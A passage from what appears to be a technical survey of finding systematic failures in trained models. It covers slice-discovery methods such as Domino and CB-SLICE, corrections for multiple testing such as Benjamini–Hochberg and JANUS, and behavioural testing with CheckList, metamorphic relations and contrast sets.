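Both programs work only if someone has recorded the relevant attribute. Image datasets sometimes include such records. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to pictures of pedestrians, using attributes such as gender, how much of the person is hidden, and size (sorted into ten bins). But hospital records are unlikely to include whether a tag is visible in the corner of an X-ray. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures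 do not always match the attributes available to developers.

### Searching the embedding

If the inputs have no attributes, a program can search their embeddings instead, on the assumption that inputs that share a problem lie close together. The methods differ in which embedding they use and what shape they assume for the group.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look for one region where the loss is high. They place a ball in the space of the classifier's last hidden layer, with centre μ, and give example i, with embedding xᵢ, the weight

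kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre of the ball and falls to 0 at the edge, and τ sets the ball's size. An optimiser moves and resizes the ball to maximise the weighted average loss. Without a limit, it would shrink the ball around the single worst example, so the weights must add up to at least a set minimum, which d'Eon and colleagues set at 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, the program reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

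On a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish. The model had learned from English text and consistently classified them as negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have revealed this, because nearly all of those with the highest loss were mislabelled, such as complaints with four- or five-star ratings. The results on chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

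Spotlight assumes that the failures form a single, roughly round region in the classifier's own embedding. GEORGE, an earlier method, assumes that they form a cluster within one class. It reduces the classifier's embedding to two dimensions and clusters each class separately, so it cannot return a group that spans several classes. Spotlight can, and one of its regions in a set of everyday photographs contained many kinds of tools that the classifier could not tell apart. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes a third method, PlaneSpot, which also reduces the last layer to two dimensions but adds the model's confidence before grouping the examples. The paper's own method groups examples by which training data influenced them. Both GEORGE and PlaneSpot depend on the groups staying separate in two dimensions.

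Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group examples that look similar and also go wrong in the same way. Domino uses a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups and estimates what each group is like. For example i, let zᵢ be the embedding, yᵢ the label and ŷᵢ the prediction. Domino chooses the groups S₁, S₂, … to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

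Each group has a Gaussian distribution of embeddings, one set of probabilities for the labels, and another for the predictions. In the X-ray example, one group could be similar-looking images that are almost always labeled "pneumonia" and almost always predicted to be "healthy". γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. At γ = 0, the method clusters the images by appearance alone. If γ is very large, the groups reduce to types of error, such as all missed cases of pneumonia, whatever the images look like.

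Domino usually takes its embedding from a separate network. For everyday images it uses CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to place an image and a matching text close together. Domino therefore relies on CLIP to represent the property that the failures share, whether or not the classifier represents it. CLIP also lets Domino suggest a name for the slice. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

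### Planted slices and Precision@10

Nobody has a complete list of the groups on which a real model fails, so researchers test these methods by planting some. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made a group rare, at 1 to 10% of its class. In others, they made the label correlate with another feature, as pneumothorax does with chest drains, or gave one group more wrong labels than the rest. They then trained a network on the altered data and kept the case if accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted group. A trained network may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method would get no credit for finding those, so for some cases the team simulated the predictions and scattered the errors outside the planted group at random.

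The usual score is Precision@10, the fraction of the ten examples most strongly belonging to a returned slice that are in the planted slice. The method is scored on its best match, so if it returns three slices, and 2, 9 and 0 of their top ten examples come from the planted slice, its score is 0.9. With several planted slices, the score is the average over them. This scoring is generous because it picks the best match using knowledge of the planted slice, which a developer would not have, so useless slices don't lower the score. It also ignores every member of a slice after the tenth.

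Domino identified 36% of the planted slices by the team's criterion, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday images, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

On photographs, with trained networks, CLIP and another general-purpose image network each beat the classifier's own embedding by nearly 15 percentage points in mean Precision@10. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a network that relies on a spurious signal has to represent it. So the classifier's own embedding should be a reasonable place to look for the hospital's tag. On correlation slices, Domino's mixture model did worse than a much simpler method that just sorts examples by their label and prediction.

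Differences in how an image was taken may be harder to find this way. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore such differences, so images from a faulty scanner may not be near each other in the embedding even if the classifier gets many of them wrong.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) uses artificial images to gain more control. Its benchmark, SpotCheck, trains networks to detect whether a picture contains a square, and makes them fail on chosen combinations of features such as background and colour. It also measures how many of the reported slices are false, which Precision@10 does not. PlaneSpot, a method from the same paper, did better than the competing methods on this benchmark. However, the artificial images vary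 in far fewer features than real photographs do.

### Describing the slice in words

When a method produces a cluster of images, a person still has to work out what they have in common. *HiBug2* (2025) avoids this by returning to the search over attributes. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, tags each image with its attributes, and the program then looks for combinations of tags with high error rates. Like SliceLine, it drops combinations that cover too few examples. The tags describe each slice, but the method can only find problems that the tags express.

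Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that such a description comes from a second model and may have little to do with why the first model failed. They work with concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable concepts from the image and then predict the class from those concepts alone. An error must therefore come from a wrongly predicted concept or from the way the model combines the concepts.

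CB-SLICE starts with the misclassified examples. For each concept, it calculates how much setting the concept to "present" or "absent" would change the predicted class, and keeps the concepts with the largest effect. It then groups the errors with a mixture model over the scores for those concepts, with extra terms that favour groups whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. It describes each group by listing the concepts that, if altered, would most change an example's membership.

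In one test, the model had to add two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE found a group of inputs on which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6, a fault that nobody had planted. In other groups, the model got all the listed concepts right but still chose the wrong class, which suggests that that combination of concepts was rare in training. The first problem calls for clearer examples of the digit 3, and the second for more examples of the rare combination.

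Konforti and colleagues compared the method with five others on four datasets. In Waterbirds, for instance, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, and the planted slices are the exceptions. Each method examined the same concept bottleneck models, and the mean Precision@10 over five runs was:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 | GEORGE | k-means | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
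| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These figures are for models that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards. When the models learned both together, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and led on every dataset.

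The team also measured what share of the whole matching slice came from the planted slice. On Waterbirds, the share was 70% for CB-SLICE and only 17% for Domino, although their Precision@10 scores were close. A developer would have seen the problem in Domino's top ten images, but collecting the whole slice for retraining would have brought in mostly images from outside the planted slice.

Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE likely led this comparison partly because it looks only at errors. It also had the advantage that its concepts included the planted problems, such as the background in Waterbirds and the color red in the digit images. Most pairs of 1s in those images were red, and the planted slice was the pairs of 1s that were not. On the tag-reading classifier, CB-SLICE could name the tag only if someone had included "tag" in the list of concepts, and the developers would first need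 a concept bottleneck version of the classifier.

Scores can also vary a lot between studies. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA. At least part of the difference from Konforti and colleagues' results comes from the set-up. Konforti and colleagues drew their Waterbirds validation images from the training data, where the exceptions are rare. Their CelebA model predicted a person's sex, while the one in *GH-ESD* predicted blonde hair. Ranking methods by scores from different papers therefore makes little sense.

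### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises, so one photograph can contain many right and wrong answers. If a method marks the whole image as an error, it mixes the correct boxes with the wrong ones, which makes the pattern of failures harder to find. Many failures also depend on how objects relate to each other. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "hidden" don't specify which object is hidden, so a phrase like "a bicycle partially hidden by a person" is a more precise description.

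In GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues have a language model propose full descriptions of possible problems, drawing on both general knowledge and captions of the data. A vision-language model then estimates the probability that each description fits each object. GH-ESD keeps a description if the detector's error rises with this probability over some part of the probability's upper range. In a test with the description "faces partially hidden by objects", judging each face separately gave a Precision@10 of 0.80, while judging whole images gave 0.60.

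To test the method more broadly, the team built a benchmark from over 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the real errors of several detectors and described 21 kinds of failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to a similar list for image segmentation. For detection, GH-ESD's Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. For the top five examples, their scores were nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.77, when both used the same language model. GH-ESD returned far fewer results, with 102 descriptions compared with HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags. Another language model rated 74% of the descriptions and 36% of the tag combinations as relevant to a known failure. The benchmark probably favours GH-ESD somewhat, because the same team wrote the benchmark's answers as full descriptions, which is the form GH-ESD produces.

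The team also used one of the slices to repair a detector, retraining it with extra weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Its average precision on bicycles, a standard score out of 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Retraining on all bicycle images without the extra weight raised it only to 28.6.

### Language models

Slicing is harder for language models because a written answer often has no single correct label, and it is unclear which attributes to slice by. Godfrey and colleagues (2025) listed this as an open problem. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids the need for labels by comparing two models and looking for kinds of words, in context, that one model predicts better than the other.

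Tjuatja and Neubig describe each word in a large collection of text by 770 numbers. The first 768 are an embedding of the word in its context, from a third model, and the last two are the probabilities that the two compared models gave to the word. Those two would have little effect among so many numbers, so the researchers scale them up to 70% of the total magnitude. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each list of numbers from a few active features out of 3,000. For each feature, they collect the 50 words that activate it most and keep the group if the two models' probabilities differ enough. A language model then labels the group, or rejects it if the words have nothing in common, and the researchers correct the labels by hand.

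They tried this on Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models. The chat version of the smallest Llama 2 model predicts text worse overall than the version without chat training, but it did better on 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished the two, including conversational phrases. The Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost identical overall scores but the largest number of distinguishing groups.

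Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether the groups reflect how the models write. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and predicted which of two models would produce each one more often. Six of the predictions were correct in 500 texts from each model. The method finds only relative weaknesses, so it will miss a kind of text that both models handle equally badly.

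## When is a high-error group a real fault, and when is it chance?

A search through enough groups will nearly always find one with a high error rate, even if the model has no systematic weakness. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 40 X-rays wrong, and an engineer splits them by a property that cannot matter, such as whether the patient's file number is even. Twenty numbers are even and 20 are odd. If the errors fall at random, the chance that at least 8 of the 10 land in the even group is

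[C(20,8)·C(20,2) + C(20,9)·C(20,1) + C(20,10)·C(20,0)] / C(40,10) = 0.032

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The even group would then have an error rate of at least 40%, against at most 10% for the odd group.

A single harmless property has only a 3.2% chance of looking this bad. But if she tries 20 harmless properties, each true of half the X-rays and unrelated to the others, the chance that at least one looks this bad is 1 − (1 − 0.032)²⁰, or 48%. With 100 properties, it is 96%.

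With more data, chance produces large gaps much less often. With 400 X-rays and 100 errors, a 30-point gap between two halves would almost never happen by chance. But slicing tools often search for small groups inside large datasets, so the comparison can easily involve only a few dozen examples again.

A large dataset also gives little protection against chance findings if the search keeps every difference that passes a significance test. Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, looked for links between star signs and illness among 10.7 million residents of Ontario. They split the residents at random into two halves and, in one half, went through 223 diagnoses until they had two for each sign with a p-value below 0.05 (the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real connection).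 People born under Scorpio, for example, were 80% more likely than others to go to hospital with lymphoid leukaemia. In the other half, 22 of the 24 links were no longer significant, and the remaining two were not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Austin and colleagues point out that if they had used clinical groups instead of star signs, someone could probably have found a plausible explanation for many of the links. An engineer could likewise explain away a chance difference in a slice such as "older patients" as a real fault.

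### Correcting for the number of tests

Slice Finder's α-investing is one way to limit these false alarms. The more common method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and compares the r-th with q·r/L, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and reports the corresponding property and all those before it.

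With ten properties and q = 0.10, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.022, 0.025 and 0.045, with the rest above 0.10, BH reports the first three. The second exceeds its limit, but BH still reports it because the third is within its limit. Testing each property separately at 0.05 would also report the fourth.

Groups often overlap, which complicates the statistics because their error rates rise and fall together. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) resamples the test data many times to estimate how much each group's result varies, uses these estimates to compute p-values, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. It proves that, with enough data, this method controls the false discovery rate for groups that do not overlap, and for overlapping groups when the outcome is binary, such as right or wrong.

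### Decoys and held-out examples

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS that estimates the role of luck by creating harmless properties. The auditor must first fix a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", before looking at the errors. An auditor who notices that many errors involve long questions, and then tests "long question" on those same errors, has already used them to select the pattern.

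JANUS divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, it calculates each property's gap, which is the error rate among examples with the property minus the error rate among examples without it. It then makes each decoy by picking a property at random and shuffling its yes/no labels among the examples. A decoy covers as many examples as the original property but has no connection with the errors, so its gap comes from chance alone.

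JANUS next looks for a threshold τ on the size of the gap. If R(τ) of the L real properties and D(τ) of the K decoys reach it, the estimated false discovery proportion is

(L/K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

Suppose we test 10 properties and 200 decoys, and 6 properties and 8 decoys have gaps of at least 25 points. Since 4% of the decoys pass, we would expect about 0.4 of 10 harmless properties to pass, so the estimated share of harmless properties among the 6 that passed is 0.4/6, or 7%. If 7 properties and 20 decoys have gaps of at least 20 points, the estimate at that threshold is 1/7, or 14%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at most 10%, so here it would use 25 points rather than 20.

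JANUS then tests the surviving properties on the holdout set. It confirms a property if the gap there has the same direction and is at least 10 points, with enough examples on both sides. This second check is needed because gaps chosen for their size tend to be exaggerated. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys, and that gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set.

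### What JANUS found

Repantis and colleagues audited Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, on three sets of questions. They built the first set themselves. Each question in it asked for a renewal code in a document full of linked tables, and some questions needed a longer chain of lookups than others. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the rest.

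JANUS confirmed six patterns on this task. Five involved the long chain, alone or combined with another property, so they probably reflect one weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables. The other two sets were samples from the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 tests understanding of long documents. JANUS confirmed no patterns on either, although SliceLine found groups with error rates of 55 to 57% on MuSiQue and 85 to 93% on LongBench v2.

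The team also ran BH on the same properties, using exact p-values calculated as shown above for the file numbers, and applied the same holdout check. To measure false alarms, they shuffled the errors 50,000 times, which removes any real pattern, and counted how often each method still confirmed something.

| | Lookup task | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (errors) | 160 (58) | 150 (66) | 115 (59) |
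| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Confirmed by JANUS | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed with BH at q = 0.10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a false alarm, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a false alarm, BH | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| True gap that JANUS confirms about 80% of the time | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. In a separate run on LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys cut its false alarms from 8.4% to 3.7%. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, BH looks like the better choice because it found the same patterns with fewer false alarms and needs no decoys. BH may miss more real patterns, but the team measured misses only for JANUS.

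Those misses are frequent. When one property raised the error rate from 40% to 50% in simulated audits of the same sizes, JANUS confirmed it less than 4% of the time. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore only weak evidence that moderate weaknesses are absent.

Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout examples an audit needs:

n ≈ z²/(δ − c)² · [(p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

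Here p₀ is the error rate outside the slice, δ is the true gap, c is the smallest gap that counts, and π is the slice's share of the examples. For an 80% chance of passing the holdout check, z is 0.84. With p₀ = 0.40, δ = 0.15 and c = 0.10, the whole holdout set needs about 275 examples if the slice covers half the data, and nearly 1,500 if it covers 5%. If the true gap is exactly 10 points, the slice passes about half the time, however much data there is.

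### What people see in a slice

JANUS and BH need a named property, so someone must first describe any slice that Domino or PlaneSpot produces. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can write these descriptions. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. For each kind, they produced four slices with Domino and four with PlaneSpot, and drew four random samples of the network's misses as a baseline.

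Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images, wrote a hypothesis describing one group on which they thought the network did badly, and marked the images that matched it. This gave 180 hypotheses.

The researchers then checked the hypotheses on new images. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, they used CLIP to rank other giraffe photographs by how well they fit the description, and selected up to 40 that matched. They called a hypothesis correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of giraffes. They found the minimum of 15 images needed for this check for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

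| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Matching images, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

In correctness, only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's slices were as coherent as Domino's, meaning that as many images fit the description, and participants found both much easier to describe than the random misses. But coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. The correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot.

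The participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three people looked at each slice. All three described the same group for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. One slice they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza.

The percentages depend on how the researchers collected the new images. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 broccoli images but only 58% of all the broccoli images, so Johnson and colleagues also used CLIP to draw their comparison sample. With two other ways of collecting or comparing images, the share of correct Domino hypotheses was 53% and 89%. Domino came first and the random misses last each time, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Some individual verdicts must also be wrong, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 15 images has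 a standard error of about 12 points.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Suppose the test data contain 100 photographs of giraffes with zebras, and the network misses the giraffe in 17 of them, its usual rate for giraffes. A tool that groups images partly by whether the network failed may return 20 of these photographs, including 15 of the misses. Someone who saw only this group, where every image shows a zebra and the network is right about only 5 of the 20, would probably conclude, wrongly, that zebras confuse the network. Its accuracy on all 100 photographs is 83%, the same as on giraffes in general.

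The description fits the images perfectly, but the images are a biased sample of the group it describes. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this explains their result, since the tools are designed to return slices with many errors. Even a large slice can be misleading if the tool left out most of the group's correct predictions.

Descriptions written by a program have the same problem. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran Domino on a strong image classifier for six kinds of object, had other models caption the slices, and collected new images that fit each caption. Depending on the captioning model, the classifier failed on 7.3% or 8.6% of the new images, compared with 11.5% of the original validation images of those objects. These averages leave out captions that made no sense or did not mention the object, which were 33% or 62% of the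 total. Even for one clear caption, which described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, the classifier failed on only 10% of the new images.

Gao and colleagues compared Domino with their own tool, AdaVision. An AdaVision user proposes a description, sees how the classifier does on new images that fit it, and revises the description. The classifier failed on 28% of further images that matched the resulting descriptions. The comparison favours AdaVision somewhat, because its users worked with the same huge collection of web images used for the final test, while Domino worked with the validation set. But the final test excluded every image the users had seen, so the high failure rate does not come from counting the same errors twice.

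### From a slice to a fault

Slices are still useful as a source of hypotheses. A statistical test can only assess groups that somebody has proposed, and people reached correct hypotheses roughly twice as often from Domino's slices as from random errors. Each hypothesis then needs a test on examples that weren't used to form it.

An engineer looking through pneumonia patients that the tag-reading classifier missed might notice that none of their X-rays has a tag. She should first define the group in words that let a colleague sort new X-rays the same way, such as "pneumonia patients with no metal tag visible in the image". She should then collect new X-rays of pneumonia patients with and without a tag, at random and without looking at the classifier's scores, and count the errors in each group. If the true error rates are 70% without a tag and 5% with one, 30 patients of each kind would give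 an expected gap of 65 points with a standard error of about 9, which leaves no serious doubt that the gap is real. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take far more patients.

Inconclusive checks are worth recording separately from failed ones. GH-ESD, which tests whether a detector's errors increase as objects fit a description more closely, rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. The test was inconclusive for cars mostly hidden by trees because there were too few examples. Zhang and colleagues report that this trend test improved the F1 score by 3.7% on average over requiring only a high error rate. The test uses the steepest slope in any window of the data, so it can also pick up slopes that are steep by chance, but a version based on correlations did about as well and remained stable after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

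Even a pattern that holds up on new examples may come from a fault in the test data. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used a language model to classify the mistakes that twelve models made on maths problems in eleven languages. Half the mistakes showed signs of more than one type, and the program recorded whichever type it checked first. With the original order of checks, the most common type for every model seemed to be noticing a necessary detail and then dropping it. Swapping two checks changed the most common type for eleven of the twelve models.

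Beesetty also asked native speakers to review a sample of the answers. The classifying model flagged dropped details 1.81 times as often as the reviewers did, but only 1.17 times as often once Beesetty excluded one pair of problems. In that pair, the Bengali and Chinese translations were missing a necessary clause, so the reference answer did not fit the question. A holdout set from the same benchmark could easily have contained the same defect and confirmed the pattern.

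The remaining test is to correct the supposed fault and see whether the errors go away. Gao and colleagues retrained their classifier on 600 images that matched 30 of AdaVision's descriptions. Accuracy on new images of those kinds rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while accuracy on the original dataset stayed at 88.4%. Retraining on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects instead raised accuracy on the new images to 82.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from extra pictures of the objects, and only the other 8.7 points are evidence that the descriptions identified what the classifier was missing.

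## Can a trained network be unit-tested?

An engineer who has confirmed that the tag-reading classifier misses untagged pneumonia patients will want to check for the problem again each time she retrains it. Programmers use unit tests for repeated checks like this. A unit test runs one piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. For a sorting function, the input might be 3, 1, 2 and the right answer 1, 2, 3. A behavioural test does the same for a trained model, rather than for the code that trained it, using only the model's inputs and outputs.

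Unit-testing a trained network is difficult because the tester has to know the correct output, and while anyone can work out how to sort a list, interpreting a new chest X-ray takes a radiologist. Software engineers call a way to decide whether an output is correct an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a machine-learning model's expected output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. Testers get round this by choosing inputs so easy that nobody disputes the answer, checking how the output changes when they alter an input, or making small edits to examples that experts have already labelled.

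### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned the first two of these ideas into a method called CheckList for models that process language. The tester draws up a grid with capabilities in the rows, such as handling negation or names, and three types of test in the columns, and tries to fill each cell. Take a sentiment classifier, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral:

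- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should leave the sentiment as it was.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the output one way, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the sentiment more positive.

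The second and third types need no labels, so a tester can run them on any tweets she collects. For the first type, templates save work. With 5 negations, 10 positive verbs and 20 nouns, the pattern "I [didn't] [love] the [food]" produces 1,000 sentences with the same label.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold. The failure rates included:

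| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Change a person's name | Invariance | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

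These figures are now out of date, and they never described typical performance because the team chose to publish tests with high failure rates. But they showed how much an ordinary test set can miss. BERT, a research model, was right on 91.5% of the validation sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the tests in the table's last row.

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave eighteen people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. A third of them worked unaided, a third received CheckList's list of capabilities, and a third received both the list and its templates. Unaided participants wrote an average of 5.8 tests each and found 2.2 problems that they rated as worth fixing. Those with the list wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 problems, and those who also had templates wrote 13.5 and found 6.2. Most of the benefit therefore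 seems to have come from the list. In a separate five-hour session, Microsoft's own team found many new problems in its service, although it already had in-house tests for some of the same capabilities, including negation.

Other researchers have since adapted CheckList to translation, hate speech, clinical text and a range of languages, according to *AutoTestForge* (2025).

### Relations between outputs

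Invariance and directional tests are simple cases of metamorphic testing, which software engineers have used since 1998. A metamorphic relation is a rule of the form

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A tester can find errors without knowing the correct outputs if she knows how the outputs for related inputs should compare. For example, a program that squares numbers should give the same result for x and −x. Similarly, a model that detects duplicate questions should give the same answer when the tester swaps the two questions. Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT changed its answer 4.4% of the time. Each change means that one of the two answers was wrong.

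*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and tests 36 of them on three language models, including GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that a sentence did not establish whether a man was performing, since he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that he was performing. The models violated the relation being tested in 18% of about 560,000 tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80%.

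Many of these failures were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 967 by hand, sampled evenly across models, tasks and relations, and judged 62% to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad edit. One test was supposed to introduce a harmless misspelling but turned "capital" into "apitpul", which changed the question too much. In other cases, the program that compared the answers compared them incorrectly, such as when it treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, though both are right.

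Rerunning a test does not remove this kind of false alarm, because a bad edit can make the test fail every time. When the team repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times, 46% of the false alarms from bad edits recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the real failures.

The tests also miss many errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes. Cho and colleagues could measure this because their data was labeled. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 29% of the tests, and the metamorphic relation flagged only about a fifth of those. The researchers suggest running the tests after every change to a model or its prompt and watching for a rise in the failure rate. False alarms do less harm in this use, as long as their rate stays roughly constant.

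### Contrast sets

An invariance test detects a model that reacts to something irrelevant, but a model that ignores its input would pass every such test. To detect a model that ignores something relevant, the tester has to change the input so that the right answer changes. *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of 29 tests for hate-speech detectors, pairs "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants". A detector that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong.

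*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) generalizes this idea. A contrast set is a sample of inputs close to an original example, each with its own correct label. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every member right. This measure is demanding because a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get every member of a four-member set right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

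For the tag-reading classifier, a contrast set could be two X-rays of the same patient, one taken during pneumonia and one after recovery, both with the hospital's tag. A network that used only the tag would give both the same diagnosis, so its consistency would be zero. Contrast sets make better use of a small number of expert labels, but they do not avoid the oracle problem, because someone still has to label the X-rays.

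### How much a result proves

Suppose the engineer pastes the tag onto 500 untagged X-rays, and the diagnosis changes for 40 of them. The failure rate is 8%, but another 500 X-rays would give a slightly different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval for a proportion p measured on n cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from 5.9% to 10.7%. If only 62% of the changes were real failures, as in Cho and colleagues' sample, the failure rate would be about 5% instead of 8%, so checking the failures by hand can matter more than adding cases.

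Even a model that passes all 500 of its tests could have a true failure rate of about 0.6%. If the tests are independent, a model with failure rate p passes them all with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 0.6%.

Both calculations assume the cases are independent, and cases from the same template usually aren't. If 500 sentences come from ten templates and the model treats all the sentences from a template alike, the tester has only ten observations. Ten passes would be compatible with failure on up to 26% of such templates. Passing also doesn't show how the model behaves outside the test. The three commercial services always rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, from which Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

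### Tests written by language models

Writing tests by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. In *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote new cases for most of HateCheck's categories, and a second model filtered them. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini to produce 3,000 contrast examples, and people reviewed a tenth of them. *PromptPex* (2025) describes a tool that derives rules from a prompt and writes unit tests for them. In a trial with 22 prompts and four models, the models gave more invalid outputs on its tests than on tests from a simpler generator.

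Generated tests can be wrong, and even a small share of bad tests can account for many of the failures. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no tests have the wrong expected answer, and that the model is right 95% of the time. It will fail about 49 of the 980 good tests and 19 of the 20 bad ones, so 28% of the failures will be false alarms. If the model improves to 99%, it will fail about 10 good tests and nearly all the bad ones, so two-thirds of the failures will be false alarms, and the tests will need more careful checking.

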